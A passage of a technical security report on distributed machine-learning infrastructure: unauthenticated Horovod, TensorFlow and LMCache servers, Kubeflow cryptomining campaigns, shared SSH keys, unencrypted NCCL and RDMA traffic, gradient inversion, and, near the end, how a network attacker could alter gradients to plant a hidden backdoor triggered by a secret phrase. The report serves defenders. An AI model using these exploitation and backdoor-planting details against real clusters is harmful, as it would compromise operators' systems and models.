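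The key-value server has no such protection. In the code that 罗西的思考 quotes, horovodrun creates a secret key but starts the key-value server without it. Horovod's Ray integration in version 0.23.0 likewise passes its rendezvous server only a log verbosity setting. Without a key, the server can't verify signatures, so it accepts unsigned requests. The ordinary launcher therefore sends the training function through an unprotected server, although Horovod on Spark sends the same function through a service that has a key.

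The function could be protected without new cryptography. The launcher could send the key to each worker over the SSH connection it already opens, and the worker could check the function's signature before loading it. Protecting the address records would take more work, because C++ code in the workers reads them and would also need to check signatures.

### No release since 2023

Horovod's maintainers are unlikely to release a fix. The newest release in CERN's package index is 0.28.1, from June 12, 2023. The Linux Foundation's *Horovod* lists the project as archived, although *Horovod Home*, from its host foundation LF AI & Data, still describes it as a "Graduate" project.

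Work on the code has slowed and may have stopped completely. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / horovod / horovod issue stats* counted six merged code changes in a year, around mid-2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded the latest repository update on April 22, 2025, about a month after CVE-2024-10190 became public, with 395 issues open. Horovod's development documentation is dated June 20, 2026, but a documentation service can rebuild pages automatically. None of this activity led to a new release.

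One database, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-40121 · Horovod · Horovod* (2026), lists versions before 0.28.2 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-31234 and recommends installing 0.28.2 or later, but CERN's list contains no such version. GitLab's entry for the flaw states that no solution is available. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-355* (2026), which covers the elastic flaw, gives 0.28.1 as the last affected version and lists nothing newer. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting horovod package, versions [0,]* (2025) also reports no fixed version for the elastic flaw.

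The recommendation is probably a mistake. Positive Technologies published it on the same day as the CVE entry, and a person or an automated process may have turned "through 0.28.1" into "fixed in 0.28.2". A team that marks the flaw as fixed because of this recommendation would still have a vulnerable server.

### Evidence of exploitation

No attack on a Horovod server through either flaw is publicly documented. In March 2025, CISA's assessment in the MITRE record listed a proof of concept for the elastic flaw. The flaw's finder received $1,500 through the bug-reporting platform huntr, according to huntr's *horovod / horovod*. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31234* (2026) reports that CISA's assessment of the newer flaw lists no exploitation.

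Both flaws have low scores in EPSS, a statistical system that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Snyk lists 1.61 percent for the elastic flaw, and Exploit Intel lists 0.69 percent for the newer one.

These low figures are consistent with the lack of known attacks. However, outsiders would find an attack on Horovod as hard to notice as one on PyTorch, because the server closes when the job ends and publishes no job history.

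### Remaining users and their options

People still install Horovod. pepy.tech's *horovod* page lists 41,518 downloads over 30 days in mid-2026, and version 0.28.1 made up 93 percent of the past quarter's downloads. These figures include downloads by automated tests, which may fetch the same package many times a day, so the number of teams using Horovod is probably far smaller.

Other products also keep Horovod in use. Databricks, which sells a data-processing platform, still has a guide to HorovodRunner, its tool for running Horovod jobs. Ray's code includes a Horovod integration, and so does PyTorch-Ignite, a library of training tools. A team may therefore have Horovod installed only because of another product.

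Teams that can change their training code can move to a maintained framework, such as PyTorch's DistributedDataParallel, to get future security fixes. Like Horovod, PyTorch accepts connections from anyone on the network without authentication, so the new job still needs a closed network.

Teams that stay with Horovod can avoid the vulnerable features:

- A job with a fixed set of machines doesn't need elastic mode. For the elastic flaw, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-12028 · Horovod · Horovod* recommends disabling the vulnerable handler or restricting access to it.
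- A job that starts from a script doesn't need to fetch its training function from the key-value server. With Gloo, it still uses a server without a login to exchange addresses.
- A team that runs Horovod on Spark can turn on Spark's RPC encryption to keep the signing key secret.

Horovod's open-source license also lets a team fix its copy of the code, though the team would then have to maintain that copy. For teams that don't, the main protection is a firewall that allows traffic only from the job's machines. A rule for a single port isn't enough, because the launcher can choose a different port for the next job.

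## Exposed interfaces in TensorFlow, Kubeflow and SSH-based launchers

TensorFlow, which Horovod can run across many machines, also has its own distributed mode, whose server runs any computation a client sends without requiring a login. Kubeflow runs machine-learning workloads on Kubernetes. Its dashboard was internal by default, but some users exposed it to the internet and attackers used it to mine cryptocurrency. DeepSpeed and MPI start their workers over SSH, which requires a login, but one key often gives access to every machine in the cluster.

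### TensorFlow's distributed server

TensorFlow can describe a calculation as a graph of operations, with arrays of numbers passing between them. In distributed training, each machine runs a server, called tf.train.Server in older code and tf.distribute.Server in TensorFlow 2. A client, normally the researcher's training script, connects to one server and sends it a graph. The server assigns parts of the graph to the machines in its configuration and returns the result.

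Suppose three of the four machines compute gradients and the fourth holds the parameters. The parameters stay in the fourth machine's memory between requests because several clients may need them. A stranger who connects as another client and knows the parameters' names can therefore run a graph of ordinary operations that copies or overwrites the model.

TensorFlow graphs can read and write files as well as do arithmetic, because training programs have to load data and save results. The server carries out these operations with the rights of the account that started it. The TensorFlow security policy warns that the server "executes the graphs it is sent without performing any checks" and tells users to regard such graphs as arbitrary code. Switching to a safer format would not solve the problem, because TensorFlow already sends graphs in a data-only format rather than pickle, and the data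 still describes a program.

PyTorch's policy has an almost identical sentence, with "workload" in place of "graphs". PyTorch's developers probably adapted the sentence from TensorFlow's policy, which would explain why it accurately describes their RPC package but not their store.

The TensorFlow developers tell operators to isolate the cluster's network, for example in a virtual private cloud, a closed network that a cloud provider sets up for one customer. In June 2026 their policy still reserved the server for internal communication and gave performance as the reason the server had no authorization or encryption.

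ModelServer, a separate program, runs trained models on request. It also requires no login by default, but a stranger can only choose inputs for graphs it has already loaded. The risk depends on the graph. For example, one that uses its input as a file name is much riskier than one that only multiplies numbers. Similarly, if a program builds a file path from a value in a saved model's checkpoint, someone who alters the checkpoint can change which files the program reads or writes.

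Other training libraries also assume a trusted network. According to Apache MXNet's *Reporting a security vulnerability*, the library does not authenticate the machines in a job and sends their data as plain text. If a user supplies a custom optimizer (the code that turns gradients into corrections), MXNet sends it as a pickle to the servers, which load it without further validation. XGBoost, a library that trains decision trees, is less exposed. It can share Python objects between workers by pickle, but according to XGBoost's *Security disclosure*, training does not use this function.

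### How Kubeflow's dashboard became public

Users reach the Kubeflow dashboard through a gateway. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) explains that this gateway was accessible only from inside the cluster by default. To see the dashboard, a researcher had to open a tunnel through the Kubernetes management interface, which normally authenticates users.

Kubernetes also lets an operator change a service's type to "load balancer", and the cloud provider then typically gives the service a public address. Some users did this to Kubeflow's gateway, and Microsoft believes they wanted to avoid the tunnel. But the tunnel had also supplied the login check, so anyone who found the public address could use the dashboard to start new containers.

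#### April 2020

More than three years before the first known ShadowRay attack, Microsoft's cloud security team noticed the same suspicious container image on many Kubernetes clusters. The image ran XMRig, the miner later found on Ray clusters too. Microsoft said the attack affected tens of clusters and was the first it had identified that specifically targeted Kubeflow.

Microsoft inferred the entry point from circumstantial evidence. Most of the affected clusters ran Kubeflow, and many had a namespace (a named section of a Kubernetes cluster) called "anonymous", the name Kubeflow suggests on a user's first visit. Either an attacker or a legitimate user could have created that namespace by accepting the suggested name on the setup page, so the presence of Kubeflow on most of the clusters is the stronger clue.

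The dashboard gave attackers two ways to start a miner:

- Kubeflow lets users create a notebook server, a web page for running Python, and choose the container image behind it. An attacker could choose an image with a miner in it.
- A notebook runs under a service account, an identity that Kubernetes gives to programs. By default, this account could start containers in its namespace, so Python code in a notebook could start the miner.

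Microsoft's summary of the campaign mentions a service account, which suggests that the attackers used the second method.

#### May 2021

In *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, Weizman (2021), a security engineer at Microsoft, describes a second wave of attacks from late May 2021. Containers started on various clusters at the same time, so he concluded that the attackers had scanned for open dashboards beforehand and kept a list. The campaign was still spreading when Microsoft published the report on June 8. Weizman calls it large-scale but doesn't say how many clusters were affected.

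This time the attackers used Kubeflow Pipelines, a tool that runs a series of steps in separate containers. One container collected details of the processors. At least two more mined cryptocurrency, using XMRig on the CPU and Ethminer on the GPU. All of them ran from official TensorFlow images, one of which already included the software for using Nvidia GPUs.

After the first campaign, Microsoft advised operators to allow only trusted images. That rule would not have stopped the second campaign, in which the attackers used genuine images and changed only the container's start command. Weizman therefore tells operators to look for TensorFlow containers and inspect their start commands. On a machine-learning cluster this can mean checking many legitimate jobs, but the malicious containers were easier to find because all their names began with "sequential-pipeline".

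Kubeflow's standard installation files from 2025 keep the gateway internal and put a login page in front of the dashboard. They also create a sample account whose password appears in the public instructions. If an operator makes the gateway public without changing that password, anyone who reads the instructions can log in.

### SSH launchers and shared keys

DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models with PyTorch, can start a job on many machines with a single command. The user lists the machines in a file, and the launcher starts the training program on each one over SSH, as Horovod's launcher does and MPI launchers commonly do.

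Typing a password for each of several hundred machines is impractical, so the account uses a key pair. The launching machine holds the private key, and every other machine stores the matching public key, which it uses to recognize the private key's owner. If jobs have to start unattended, operators usually leave the private key without a passphrase, so anyone who copies the key file can log in as that account.

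This is still much better than no login. A stranger who finds an SSH port can't start a process, but a single request is enough on an open Ray dashboard or TensorFlow server. An intruder can exploit the weakness only after taking over one machine.

In principle, only the launching machine needs the private key. But many clusters keep users' home directories on a shared disk, which makes the key file available on every machine. Open MPI, a widely used version of MPI, also gives operators a reason to allow logins in all directions. To start large jobs faster, it can have machines that are already running log in to further ones. If *n* machines all hold the key, there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible logins between them, compared with *n* − 1 if only the launching machine has it:

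- 4 machines: 12 possible logins instead of 3
- 1,000 machines: 999,000 possible logins instead of 999

Because the key is on all 1,000 machines, an intruder who breaks into the least protected one can log in to the other 999. The SSH servers are working correctly when they accept these logins, because the key is valid.

Bishop Fox and Oligo Security found private keys on Ray clusters, so key theft is a realistic danger. A stolen key works just as well if DeepSpeed or MPI started the job.

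The SSH login also protects only the launch. DeepSpeed's workers then find each other through PyTorch Distributed, so they open the same unauthenticated store as a job started with torchrun.

#### CVE-2024-43497

The catalogue contains an entry titled "DeepSpeed Remote Code Execution Vulnerability". GCVE's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) classifies the flaw as a command injection, like the one in Ray's profiler, and lists versions from 0.1.1 up to, but not including, 0.15.1 as affected. The public description, which OSV's *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) reproduces, only repeats the title, so it does not show whether the flaw involves an open port.

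Wiz's *CVE-2024-43497* lists a severity score of 7.8 from NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, and 8.4 from Microsoft. Both scores are for a local attack, which requires existing access to the machine, so they fit poorly with the word "remote". They differ only in whether the attacker needs an account there. STAR Labs' *CVE-2024-43497* (2024) shows 7.8 next to Microsoft's severity rating of Important, so Microsoft may have revised its score.

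The command injection could plausibly be in the launcher, which assembles commands for other machines, but the one-line description does not identify the component. CVSS counts an SSH session as local access, so someone with a stolen key could meet the local-access requirement. They could already run commands under the stolen account, though, so they would gain something only if DeepSpeed ran with greater rights. CISA's assessment in GCVE's record lists no exploitation, and Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely". Version 0.15.1 contains the fix, but upgrading does not address the risk of one SSH key giving access to every machine.

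### LMCache and pickle on an open port

LMCache is software for serving models, not training them. It stores the KV caches that programs such as vLLM produce, so those programs don't have to process the same text again. The cache is normally kept in the program that runs the model and can disappear when that program restarts. Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths* that LMCache's multiprocess mode avoids this by moving the cache to a separate server. Workers reached that server through a port that didn't require a login.

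On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that a single message to this port could run code on the server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains how the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, works. Messages arrived through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and could contain pickled data. The server unpickled this data while reading the message, before checking the message's type.

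OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) explains that LMCache encoded most of the message in MessagePack, which is safer than pickle because it holds only data, but had added an extension whose contents went to pickle. That extension undid the protection for the whole port.

By default, the server listened only on its own machine. Unlike the PyTorch store behind vLLM's CVE-2025-47277, it used its configured address, so other machines could not reach it if the operator kept the default. But LMCache's example Kubernetes configuration made the server listen on every interface, and LMCache's official containers ran it as root. A team that copied the example could therefore give an intruder root rights in the container, much as Ray's templates had opened dashboards that were closed by default. JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach.

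#### The same mistake in other projects

LMCache's developers could have known about the problem. The first affected version, 0.3.9, came out in October 2025. A month later, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Lumelsky of Oligo Security had found the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in inference software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky called the pattern ShadowMQ and traced it to Meta's Llama framework, saying it had spread as developers reused code. It is unclear whether LMCache's code has the same origin. The flaw stayed in LMCache's releases for almost a year after the report.

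OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes a KTransformers server that, in one mode, listened on all interfaces by default. Also in 2026, Orca Security reported three deserialization flaws in SGLang, two of which let unauthenticated attackers run code if certain features were open to the network. Lumelsky's report had already included SGLang.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* shows how easily this happens. LMDeploy, another program for running models, received messages with a function that reads from ZeroMQ and unpickles the result in one call. It checked the object's type only after unpickling it, as in one of PyTorch's object collectives. The word "pickle" doesn't appear in the line that receives the message, so a reviewer could easily miss the unpickling.

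#### The fix

LMCache had no fixed version when JFrog published its findings, but version 0.5.6 was available by October 16. According to OffSeq, that version replaces the pickled data with MessagePack data limited to certain types, and its containers no longer run as root. LMCache's *Request Transport* confirms that the new format closes this route to code execution. LMCache's *Deployment Guide* notes that the Kubernetes example now accepts connections only from the same machine.

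The port still requires no login unless the operator sets a key. LMCache's *Configuration Reference* also lists a feature, off by default, that runs Python code sent by a caller. The developers tell operators to treat the feature as full remote code execution. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user had filed six more reports, which allege, among other things, that strangers can read cached data belonging to different customers. The Hacker News found no confirmation from the maintainers.

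A stranger who reaches an updated server can no longer run code through this flaw, but may still be able to use the cache. In the quick-start example for the LMCache server command, the server still listens on 0.0.0.0 with no key set.

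## Unencrypted traffic between training machines

By default, PyTorch, Ray and NCCL send their traffic unencrypted, so someone who controls a switch or another machine on its path can read it. Operators can turn on encryption for some of this traffic, but NCCL's own encryption doesn't cover RDMA, the kind of connection many large clusters use for speed.

### How much data a training step sends

The amount of traffic depends on the size of the model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of a full set of gradients is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per value. A model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient therefore produces 14 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

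Suppose eight machines each hold a full copy of this model and have to add up their gradients. If they all sent everything to one machine, its link would become a bottleneck, so they usually form a ring in which each machine sends data only to the next. This is a ring all-reduce:

1. Every machine cuts its gradients into eight parts of 1.75 GB.
2. In each of seven rounds, every machine passes one part to its neighbor, which adds its own values. At the end, each machine holds the finished sum for one part.
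3. Seven more rounds carry the finished parts around the ring.

Each machine sends 14 parts:

2 × 7/8 × 14 GB = 24.5 GB

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes at least 0.49 seconds. Each machine receives the same amount in that time.

When a model is split in other ways, the machines send other data. If one machine holds the first half of the layers and another holds the second half, the first sends the second its intermediate results, called activations. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of the activations by multiplying the number of texts, the length of each text, the width of the model (how many values represent each word piece) and the bytes per value. Four texts of 4,096 word pieces, in a model with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per value, come to about 134 megabytes. If the model is too large for one machine, the machines may also send each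 other parameters at every step.

### Encryption in NCCL, Gloo and Ray

| Traffic | Carrier | Encrypted by default | Available encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data between GPUs on an ordinary network | NCCL over TCP | No | TLS, if the NCCL build includes it and the program sets a key |
| Data between GPUs on an RDMA network | NCCL over InfiniBand or RoCE | No | None in NCCL; some network cards can encrypt RoCE |
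| Data between CPUs | Gloo | No | TLS, if the PyTorch build includes it |
| Ray's control traffic | gRPC | No | TLS with a certificate for each machine |

NVIDIA's *Setup*, a page of the NCCL guide, makes users responsible for running the library on a secure network. Users who want encryption have to build NCCL with OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and set the same secret key of at least 32 bytes in every process before it starts to communicate. NCCL uses this key to verify the other side and to derive new encryption keys for each connection. The secret key can prevent outsiders from connecting, unlike the "magic value", which keeps jobs from mixing by accident. If NCCL lacks TLS support or receives an invalid key, it reports an error instead of continuing unencrypted.

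The program still has to deliver the key to every machine. In a PyTorch job, TCPStore would be convenient for this, but its messages are unencrypted, so a listener could copy the key. A launcher that already uses SSH could deliver it more safely. Teams should also check that their version has the option, which isn't listed among the new features in NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*.

A bigger limitation is that the encryption covers only NCCL's TCP connections. It leaves out RDMA, shared memory, plugins with their own transport, and NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. A team with an RDMA network can therefore turn on TLS and protect NCCL's start-up messages while its gradients still travel unencrypted.

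Whether NVLink traffic can be encrypted depends on the GPU generation. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 don't encrypt NVLink traffic in Protected PCIe mode. The newer Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts it at nearly full speed, and a user later reported that this worked on machines with eight Blackwell GPUs.

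On Linux, Gloo uses plain TCP unless the operator selects TLS with the environment variable GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT. Other variables supply the private key, the certificate and the certificate authority, according to the PyTorch 2.6 source file *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*. The setting works only if PyTorch was compiled with Gloo's TLS code. Otherwise the program appears to stop with an "unsupported gloo device" error, so an operator is unlikely to mistake an unencrypted job for an encrypted one. The setting has no effect on NCCL or TCPStore.

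Operators turn on Ray's TLS by setting RAY_USE_TLS to 1. Without encryption, someone listening on the network can pick up Ray's login tokens. Ray's sample Kubernetes setup gives the certificate authority's private key to the scripts that create each machine's certificate at startup. This is convenient for clusters that grow and shrink, but an intruder who obtains the key can create a valid certificate for any machine. The authority's own certificate in the sample lasts ten years. Ray's TLS doesn't protect the gradients of a PyTorch job running under Ray, because the workers exchange those through NCCL or Gloo.

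### Memory access without encryption

On an ordinary TCP connection, each machine's operating system handles the data. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine's network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving the processors. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a pair of servers with 40 Gb/s cards. RDMA reached 37.2 Gb/s with a delay of 0.74 microseconds, while TCP reached 21.6 Gb/s with a delay of 8.95 microseconds.

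RDMA runs over InfiniBand, a separate type of network, or over Ethernet, usually as RoCE. According to PyTorch, NCCL is its only built-in backend that supports InfiniBand directly.

Bångsbo and colleagues write that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. InfiniBand has several kinds of "keys", but NVIDIA explains that they are access tokens and are not used for cryptography. A partition key determines which machines may exchange packets, and a memory key determines which region of memory a connection may read or write. The receiving card checks these keys and discards a packet if they are wrong.

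The checks block a sender who doesn't know the right values. But packets carry those values unencrypted, and Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues note that an eavesdropper on the network can read sensitive data and change packets in transit. They propose a replacement, sRDMA, in which the network cards encrypt and authenticate each message.

NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* says the reason for using tokens is that encrypting every byte can slow the network.

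### The cost of encryption

A machine has to encrypt 50 gigabytes per second to fill a 400 Gb/s link with encrypted traffic. *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, a code change to Google's encryption library BoringSSL, includes measured speeds for AES-256-GCM. This cipher is common in TLS and also detects altered messages.

| Server processor | Speed, 16,384-byte messages | Cores needed | Speed, 1,420-byte messages | Cores needed |
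|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Genoa | 10.1 GB/s | 5.0 | 5.4 GB/s | 9.3 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 12.7 GB/s | 3.9 | 6.0 GB/s | 8.3 |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | 14.0 GB/s | 3.6 | 6.6 GB/s | 7.6 |

The core counts assume that each measured speed is for a single core, as is usual in such tests. TLS can encrypt data in pieces of 16,384 bytes, while 1,420 bytes is about the size of an ordinary network packet. Decryption runs at about the same speed as encryption, so a machine sending and receiving at the full rate needs about 7 to 10 cores with large pieces, or 15 to 18 with small ones. Old software can double the number of cores needed. BoringSSL's previous code reached only 4.2 to 5.2 GB/s on the same three processors.

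Large training servers often have eight GPUs, each with its own 400 Gb/s network card. If all eight links were full in both directions, encryption would occupy roughly 57 to 79 CPU cores even with large pieces, which could be most of the cores in the server. The links are not full all the time, but performance is still a serious reason to leave gradients unencrypted on such machines.

Core counts also omit part of the overhead on an RDMA network, because the job has to switch from RDMA to TCP to use NCCL's TLS. In the test by Bångsbo and colleagues, TCP was 42 percent slower than RDMA before any encryption. They used ConnectX-3 cards, which are several generations old, so the slowdown on a new cluster may be quite different.

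#### Encryption in the network card

A network card can encrypt data on its way out, which avoids the work for the processor and can keep RDMA. NVIDIA's *ConnectX NICs* lists hardware encryption on the 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 for TLS and two other protocols:

- IPsec encrypts packets all the way from one machine to another. NVIDIA's *ConnectX 7*, the card's datasheet, lists it for RoCE and Ethernet.
- MACsec encrypts a single link, for example from a machine to a switch. The switch can still read the data, so MACsec doesn't help if an intruder controls the switch.

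Operators have to configure these features, and the hardware may not reach its advertised speed with encryption on. NVIDIA's *Networking MLNX_OFED Software* warns of a possible bandwidth limit on the older ConnectX-6 Dx when IPsec makes up a large part of traffic at 100 Gb/s or more.

IPsec also has no information about which job a packet belongs to, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*. Two jobs that share a pair of machines can share protection, so their traffic is not necessarily separate. Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI networks, has a security layer meant to fix this. The standard's first full specification came out in June 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*. BTW Media lists this end-to-end security as optional, so buying Ultra Ethernet equipment doesn't guarantee that training traffic is encrypted.

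Researchers have tried to add encryption to cheaper or more flexible hardware. Bångsbo and colleagues programmed a network switch to encrypt RDMA packets and reached 1.9 Gb/s. At that rate, one machine's 24.5 GB would take 103 seconds to transfer instead of 0.49, though they describe the result as viable for production use. The switch has no encryption hardware, so every 16 bytes must pass through it ten times. With 256-byte payloads, packet loss rose to 18 percent even at a very low load.

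*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) puts encryption inside a programmable network card, which the data passes through anyway. However, both projects use AES in ECB mode, which always turns the same 16-byte block into the same encrypted block. Each block holds eight gradient values, so if many gradients are zero, a listener can see where the zeros are without breaking the encryption. ECB also doesn't detect altered data, and Bångsbo and colleagues exclude tampering from the attacks their design addresses.

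#### Encryption by a cloud provider

A team using a managed training service can have the provider set up encryption. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* describes an option in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, that encrypts traffic between the containers of a job. AWS recommends encryption between machines for healthcare customers, but the option can lengthen training. SageMaker runs jobs in a private network by default, so they have some protection from outsiders even without encryption.

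### What a listener can learn

Switches on a modern network normally send a packet only toward its destination, so an eavesdropper's machine elsewhere on the network doesn't automatically receive a copy. To see the traffic, the eavesdropper has to control a switch, redirect the traffic or break into one of the job's machines. Encrypting the traffic doesn't protect against a break-in, because the compromised machine decrypts whatever it receives.

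Control traffic is the smallest part of what an eavesdropper could record, but it may be the most useful because it can contain passwords, login tokens and the researchers' code. A stolen password may also work on systems outside the cluster.

At the start of many jobs, one worker also sends its copy of the model's parameters over the network to all the others, a single transfer of 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Someone who records that transfer and every later gradient can, in principle, repeat each update and end up with the trained model, provided they also know or guess the training settings, such as the step size. If the team started from a public model, the listener can download the starting parameters instead of recording them.

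Recording a complete run takes a lot of storage, because one machine sends 245 terabytes over 10,000 steps. A listener would do better to wait until a worker saves a finished checkpoint to shared storage over an unencrypted connection, or until a replacement machine joins and receives a copy of the model.

The sum in a ring all-reduce might seem to hide what each machine contributed, but it doesn't hide it from someone who sees both the incoming and the outgoing link of one machine. For each part of the gradients, the machine receives a partial sum, adds its own values and passes the result on:

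own contribution = outgoing sum − incoming sum

The listener recovers the machine's own gradients by subtracting, apart from small rounding errors. This matters for the privacy of the training data because one machine's gradients come from far fewer examples than the total for all eight. NCCL can also use patterns other than a ring, which would require a different subtraction.

### Rebuilding training data from gradients

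Gradients are computed from the training data, and someone who intercepts them can sometimes reconstruct that data, an attack called gradient inversion. Early demonstrations, from 2019 onward, mostly used small images and small batches (the sets of examples a machine processes in one step). The attacker's program started with random noise and adjusted it until its gradient matched the captured one. Those results are a poor guide to how well the attack works on large language models, which train on long texts with many examples at once.

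For a language model, the limit depends on the batch size and the width of the model. A layer of the model multiplies an input vector *x* by a table of weights. If there is only one input, the gradient for that table is δ*x*ᵀ, where δ measures the error at the layer's output. Every row of the gradient is then a copy of *x* multiplied by some number, so the listener can read off the input almost directly. With *n* inputs, the layer's gradient *G* is a sum:

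*G* = δ₁*x*₁ᵀ + δ₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + δₙ*x*ₙᵀ

Each row is now a mixture of all the inputs. As long as *n* is smaller than the width *d*, these mixtures cover only part of the space of possible vectors. A listener who has the model's weights can guess a piece of text, calculate the vector it would produce and check whether that vector lies in that part. The vector from a wrong guess almost never does. Once *n* reaches *d*, the mixtures can cover the whole space, so every guess passes the check, whether right or wrong.

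After the first layer, the vector for each word piece depends on the surrounding text, so *n* is roughly the number of word pieces in the batch. A width of 4,096 is common for models with about 7 billion parameters. Compare two jobs on one machine:

- Fine-tuning on four medical notes of 200 word pieces each gives an *n* of about 800. This is well below 4,096, so the notes are at risk.
- Pretraining on four texts of 4,096 word pieces each gives an *n* of about 16,384. This is four times the limit, so the check no longer works.

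A wider model raises the limit, so it can expose more text from the same batch. Many programs sum gradients over several batches before sending them, which increases *n* and offers some protection. Rounding to two bytes also makes the check less reliable near the limit. These constraints apply to one method, and a listener with other information about the data might do better.

A listener can learn which word pieces a batch contained, even if the batch is large. A language model's input table has one row for each word piece. If the model uses a separate table for its output, only the input rows for word pieces in the batch receive a gradient. The listener doesn't learn their order, but a rare name or product code could still stand out.

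AWS points out that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as its weights, and not the training dataset. But if a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few short records at a time, the transmitted gradients may be enough to rebuild those records.

### What an attacker could change

Someone who can alter packets as well as read them can interfere with the training. The easiest attack is to stop the training by putting an invalid number in a gradient. This makes the sum of the gradients invalid, and the update can then spread the error to every copy of the model. The team would probably notice quickly and restart from a saved checkpoint.

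A subtle change is harder to detect. In the ring of eight machines, the effect depends on when the attacker makes it:

- During the first seven rounds, the machines are still adding. A false value goes into the finished sum that all eight receive, so their copies stay identical and comparing them reveals nothing.
- During the last seven rounds, the machines pass on finished sums. Only those further along the ring receive the false value, so the copies begin to differ and a comparison would show it.

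Averaging over eight machines dilutes a change made during the first seven rounds, so the attacker has to add eight times the change they want. To give the model a hidden behavior, such as a harmful answer to a secret phrase, the attacker could calculate gradients on their own examples and add them to the sum. This would have much the same effect as adding those examples to the training data. The attacker would need a copy of the current model, considerable computing power and precise control over the traffic at many steps. Many training programs also cap the total size of a gradient, which would limit the effect of each change.

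An attacker who can write to a machine that stores the training data or checkpoints could achieve the same result much more easily. Tampering on the network is more attractive to someone who controls a switch but can't log in to any of the job's machines.

Replacing a pickled object in transit between workers can run code on the receiving machine, but changing gradients doesn't. RDMA can also carry memory pages that contain program code, and Taranov and colleagues warn that altering these packets can inject code into the receiving machine.

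InfiniBand's built-in checks offer little protection against such changes. Each packet on a reliable connection has a sequence number and two checksums that detect accidental damage. The checksums don't depend on a secret, so an attacker who changes a packet can calculate new ones. With AES-GCM, the attacker would need the encryption key.

### ReDMArk and the security of RDMA

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested InfiniBand's protections against attackers inside the network and attackers on one of the connected machines, and concluded that the protections were insufficient against both. According to a talk by Taranov (2021), the work covers ten vulnerabilities and six implemented attacks, and proposes eight countermeasures.

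In one attack, the attacker impersonates a legitimate sender by forging a packet. In others, the attacker breaks connections, uses up the card's resources or accesses memory without permission. Some weaknesses depend on how a program uses RDMA. Taranov lists programs that put all their connections in a single protection domain, the group within which a memory key is valid. A key from one connection then also works on the others. This matters more on a storage server with many customers than in a training job whose workers all belong to one team.

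NVIDIA presents the same protections much more favorably. Its article on multilayered security states that memory keys prevent unauthorized reads and writes even during an active attack, and that hardware identifiers make spoofing "nearly impossible". But NVIDIA's security guide warns that an untrusted network card could report a false identifier. The guide recommends listing every expected device and connection in a file, so that the network's management software can reject any others. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* also cautions that partitioning does not protect an InfiniBand network, which is only as secure as its least secure machine.

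The protections make an attack harder, especially if the operator turns them all on. They don't encrypt anything, so they can't keep data secret from someone who reads the packets. ReDMArk's results are therefore most relevant to networks that several customers share or that an intruder can already access. An attacker has far fewer opportunities on a closed network used by one trusted team.

In later slides on preventing packet injection, Taranov suggests adding the sender's connection number to each packet, having applications authenticate each other, and using an encrypted transport such as sRDMA. Encrypted transport has become more practical since 2021 because some network cards can now encrypt RoCE traffic and Ultra Ethernet includes an optional security layer. For InfiniBand, NVIDIA has introduced ready-made security profiles that let operators apply a set of protections at once. These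 profiles reduce configuration errors but don't add encryption.

ReDMArk describes demonstrations by researchers, not a break-in at a company. In the public accounts of attacks on Ray clusters, intruders submitted jobs rather than capturing gradients sent between machines. These accounts are weak evidence about how often interception happens, because a listener who only copies packets leaves no trace in the job history.

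## Whether a missing login counts as a vulnerability

Anyscale and its critics agree that a stranger who reaches an unprotected Ray dashboard can run code on the cluster, but they disagree about whether this is a vulnerability in Ray or a mistake by whoever exposed the dashboard. The label matters because many security tools take their warnings from the CVE catalogue. Similar cases have had different outcomes in the catalogue, and the product maintainers' position explains those outcomes at least as well as any technical principle.

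### Anyscale's argument

Anyscale's defense of the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, has three premises:

1. Ray exists to run the code that people submit to it.
2. Ray's documentation restricts it to networks that only trusted machines can reach.
3. Exposing Ray to anyone else is therefore the operator's error.

In its November 2023 statement, Anyscale placed Ray's "security boundary" outside the cluster, in line with the trusted network assumption. It said the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug", but acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree.

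#### Ray's purpose

Ray's purpose requires it to run submitted code, but not for everyone. SSH servers also run commands for people on other machines, but they check a key first. Anyscale's hosted service already authenticated its users when open-source Ray did not.

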